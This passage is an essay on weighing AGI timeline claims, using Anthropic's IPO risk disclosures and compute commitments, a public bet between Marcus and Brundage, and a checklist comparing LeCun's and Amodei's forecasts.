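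The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence that its executives expect AGI soon. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, but they would struggle to sue over one that it listed and that never happened, so lawyers list everything. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). After Amodei had spent years warning about catastrophe in public, it would have been reckless to omit it. Anthropic would probably have included the passage whether or not its executives expected AGI soon, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

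Readers of the filing also disagree about its tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it gives little attention to the risks to everyone else. Both reactions make sense, since the risk section is meant to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares.

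In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, but it gave no date. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, contrasts this with Amodei's statement in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The missing date is weak evidence that Amodei privately doubts his forecast, because companies have legal reasons to avoid forecasts while they are selling shares. A 1971 release from the US securities regulator, which Michaely and Womack cite, told companies to avoid predicting their revenue or earnings in that period. *Conflict or Credibility*, a paper on analysts' conflicts, argues that liability makes even true good news too risky for a company to state, and that biased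 analysts were useful because they could hint at it.

Anthropic's description of its business plan is more informative. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Executives who thought AI would be unable to do such research for decades would be taking a legal risk by telling shareholders that the business depended on it. The description doesn't give a date for AGI, but it is harder to dismiss than an interview. LeCun's side has nothing comparable, because AMI Labs has not sold shares to the public.

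A company's spending shows what it expects more clearly than most of its statements do, though it's easy to overinterpret. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of more than $530 billion for computing over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The total averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, computing cost Anthropic 48 percent of its revenue. At that share, it would need annual revenue of about $110 billion to $138 billion, which is 1.6 to 2 times its rate in the third quarter. The $895 billion in total commitments it disclosed a week later would probably require even more.

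The contracts suggest that Anthropic expects to grow a great deal and keep the business it gains. Paying for them wouldn't require AGI, because a company could earn enough by selling very good programming tools. Much of the money will also come from shareholders and customers, so the contracts put less of Amodei's own wealth at risk than the totals suggest. Spending is most revealing when it contradicts what a company says. If a chief executive dismissed AI as a fad while signing 15-year contracts for data centers, investors would learn more from the contracts.

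Bets make people pay for being wrong, but the sums are usually small. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. On the money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance of succeeding. It makes sense for Marcus at any lower probability, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how skeptical he is. Both men's reputations are worth far more than the stakes, and a public bet brings attention whoever wins. Someone who expects AGI to make money worthless, or to end in disaster, also has little reason to care about winnings paid afterward.

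### One checklist for both sides

The same questions can be put to a prominent skeptic and to a prominent executive with a short timeline.

| Question | Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did he predict? | LLMs alone will never reach human-level AI, but another method might in several years to a decade, or much later | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
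| Who gains if people believe him? | His company, mainly through investors | His company, through investors, customers and recruits |
| Has he said it at a cost? | Partly, since it was awkward for Meta | His warnings of danger may put off customers, but his short timeline mostly helps |
| What can outsiders check? | Tests of world models against LLMs | Independent tests of Claude, and revenue in securities filings |
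| How did his two scored predictions turn out? | One right, one wrong | One right, one wrong |
| What would he say if he were wrong? | Probably the same thing for several years | Probably the same thing until his deadline passed |

LeCun does better on the third question, since he held his view of LLMs before he started his company, and it hurt him somewhat at Meta. But his sincerity doesn't settle the last question. He has said the same thing since 2022, through ChatGPT, reasoning models and AI-generated proofs, and might keep saying it even if LLMs were about to reach human level. His statement that LLMs are a dead end should therefore, by itself, shift a listener's view only slightly. His timeline did shorten in 2024, which suggests that he responds to events to some extent, although the change also suited someone who would soon be raising money.

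Amodei's forecast is easier to judge than LeCun's "never" because it has a date. If AI still isn't better than almost all people at almost everything by the end of 2027, he will have been wrong, and he can't postpone the date without others noticing. Until then, his forecast has much the same weakness as LeCun's, because it is hard to picture Anthropic's chief executive telling shareholders that AGI is 20 years away. His access to unreleased models should count for something, but underwriters had inside knowledge too, and investors would have done better to ignore their recommendations.

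The checklist gives more weight to evidence that outsiders can verify. If independent researchers find that a small world model can run a factory robot that the best LLMs cannot, that result supports LeCun's view even though he profits from it. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can finish support Amodei's view in the same way. Listeners should also update much more on a surprising concession, such as LeCun saying that LLMs might reach human level or Amodei moving his date into the 2040s, than on either man repeating himself.

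A listener who gives both men's words about the same small weight will barely change their own forecast, so the forecast they start with matters. The superforecasters' median of 2047, which assumed that AGI would arrive this century, is a reasonable starting point because few of them have much to gain from the answer. They gave it in the spring of 2026, before AI resolved dozens of well-known problems in mathematics. Those results are a good reason to move the date earlier, and anyone can check the proofs without trusting the companies whose models found them.
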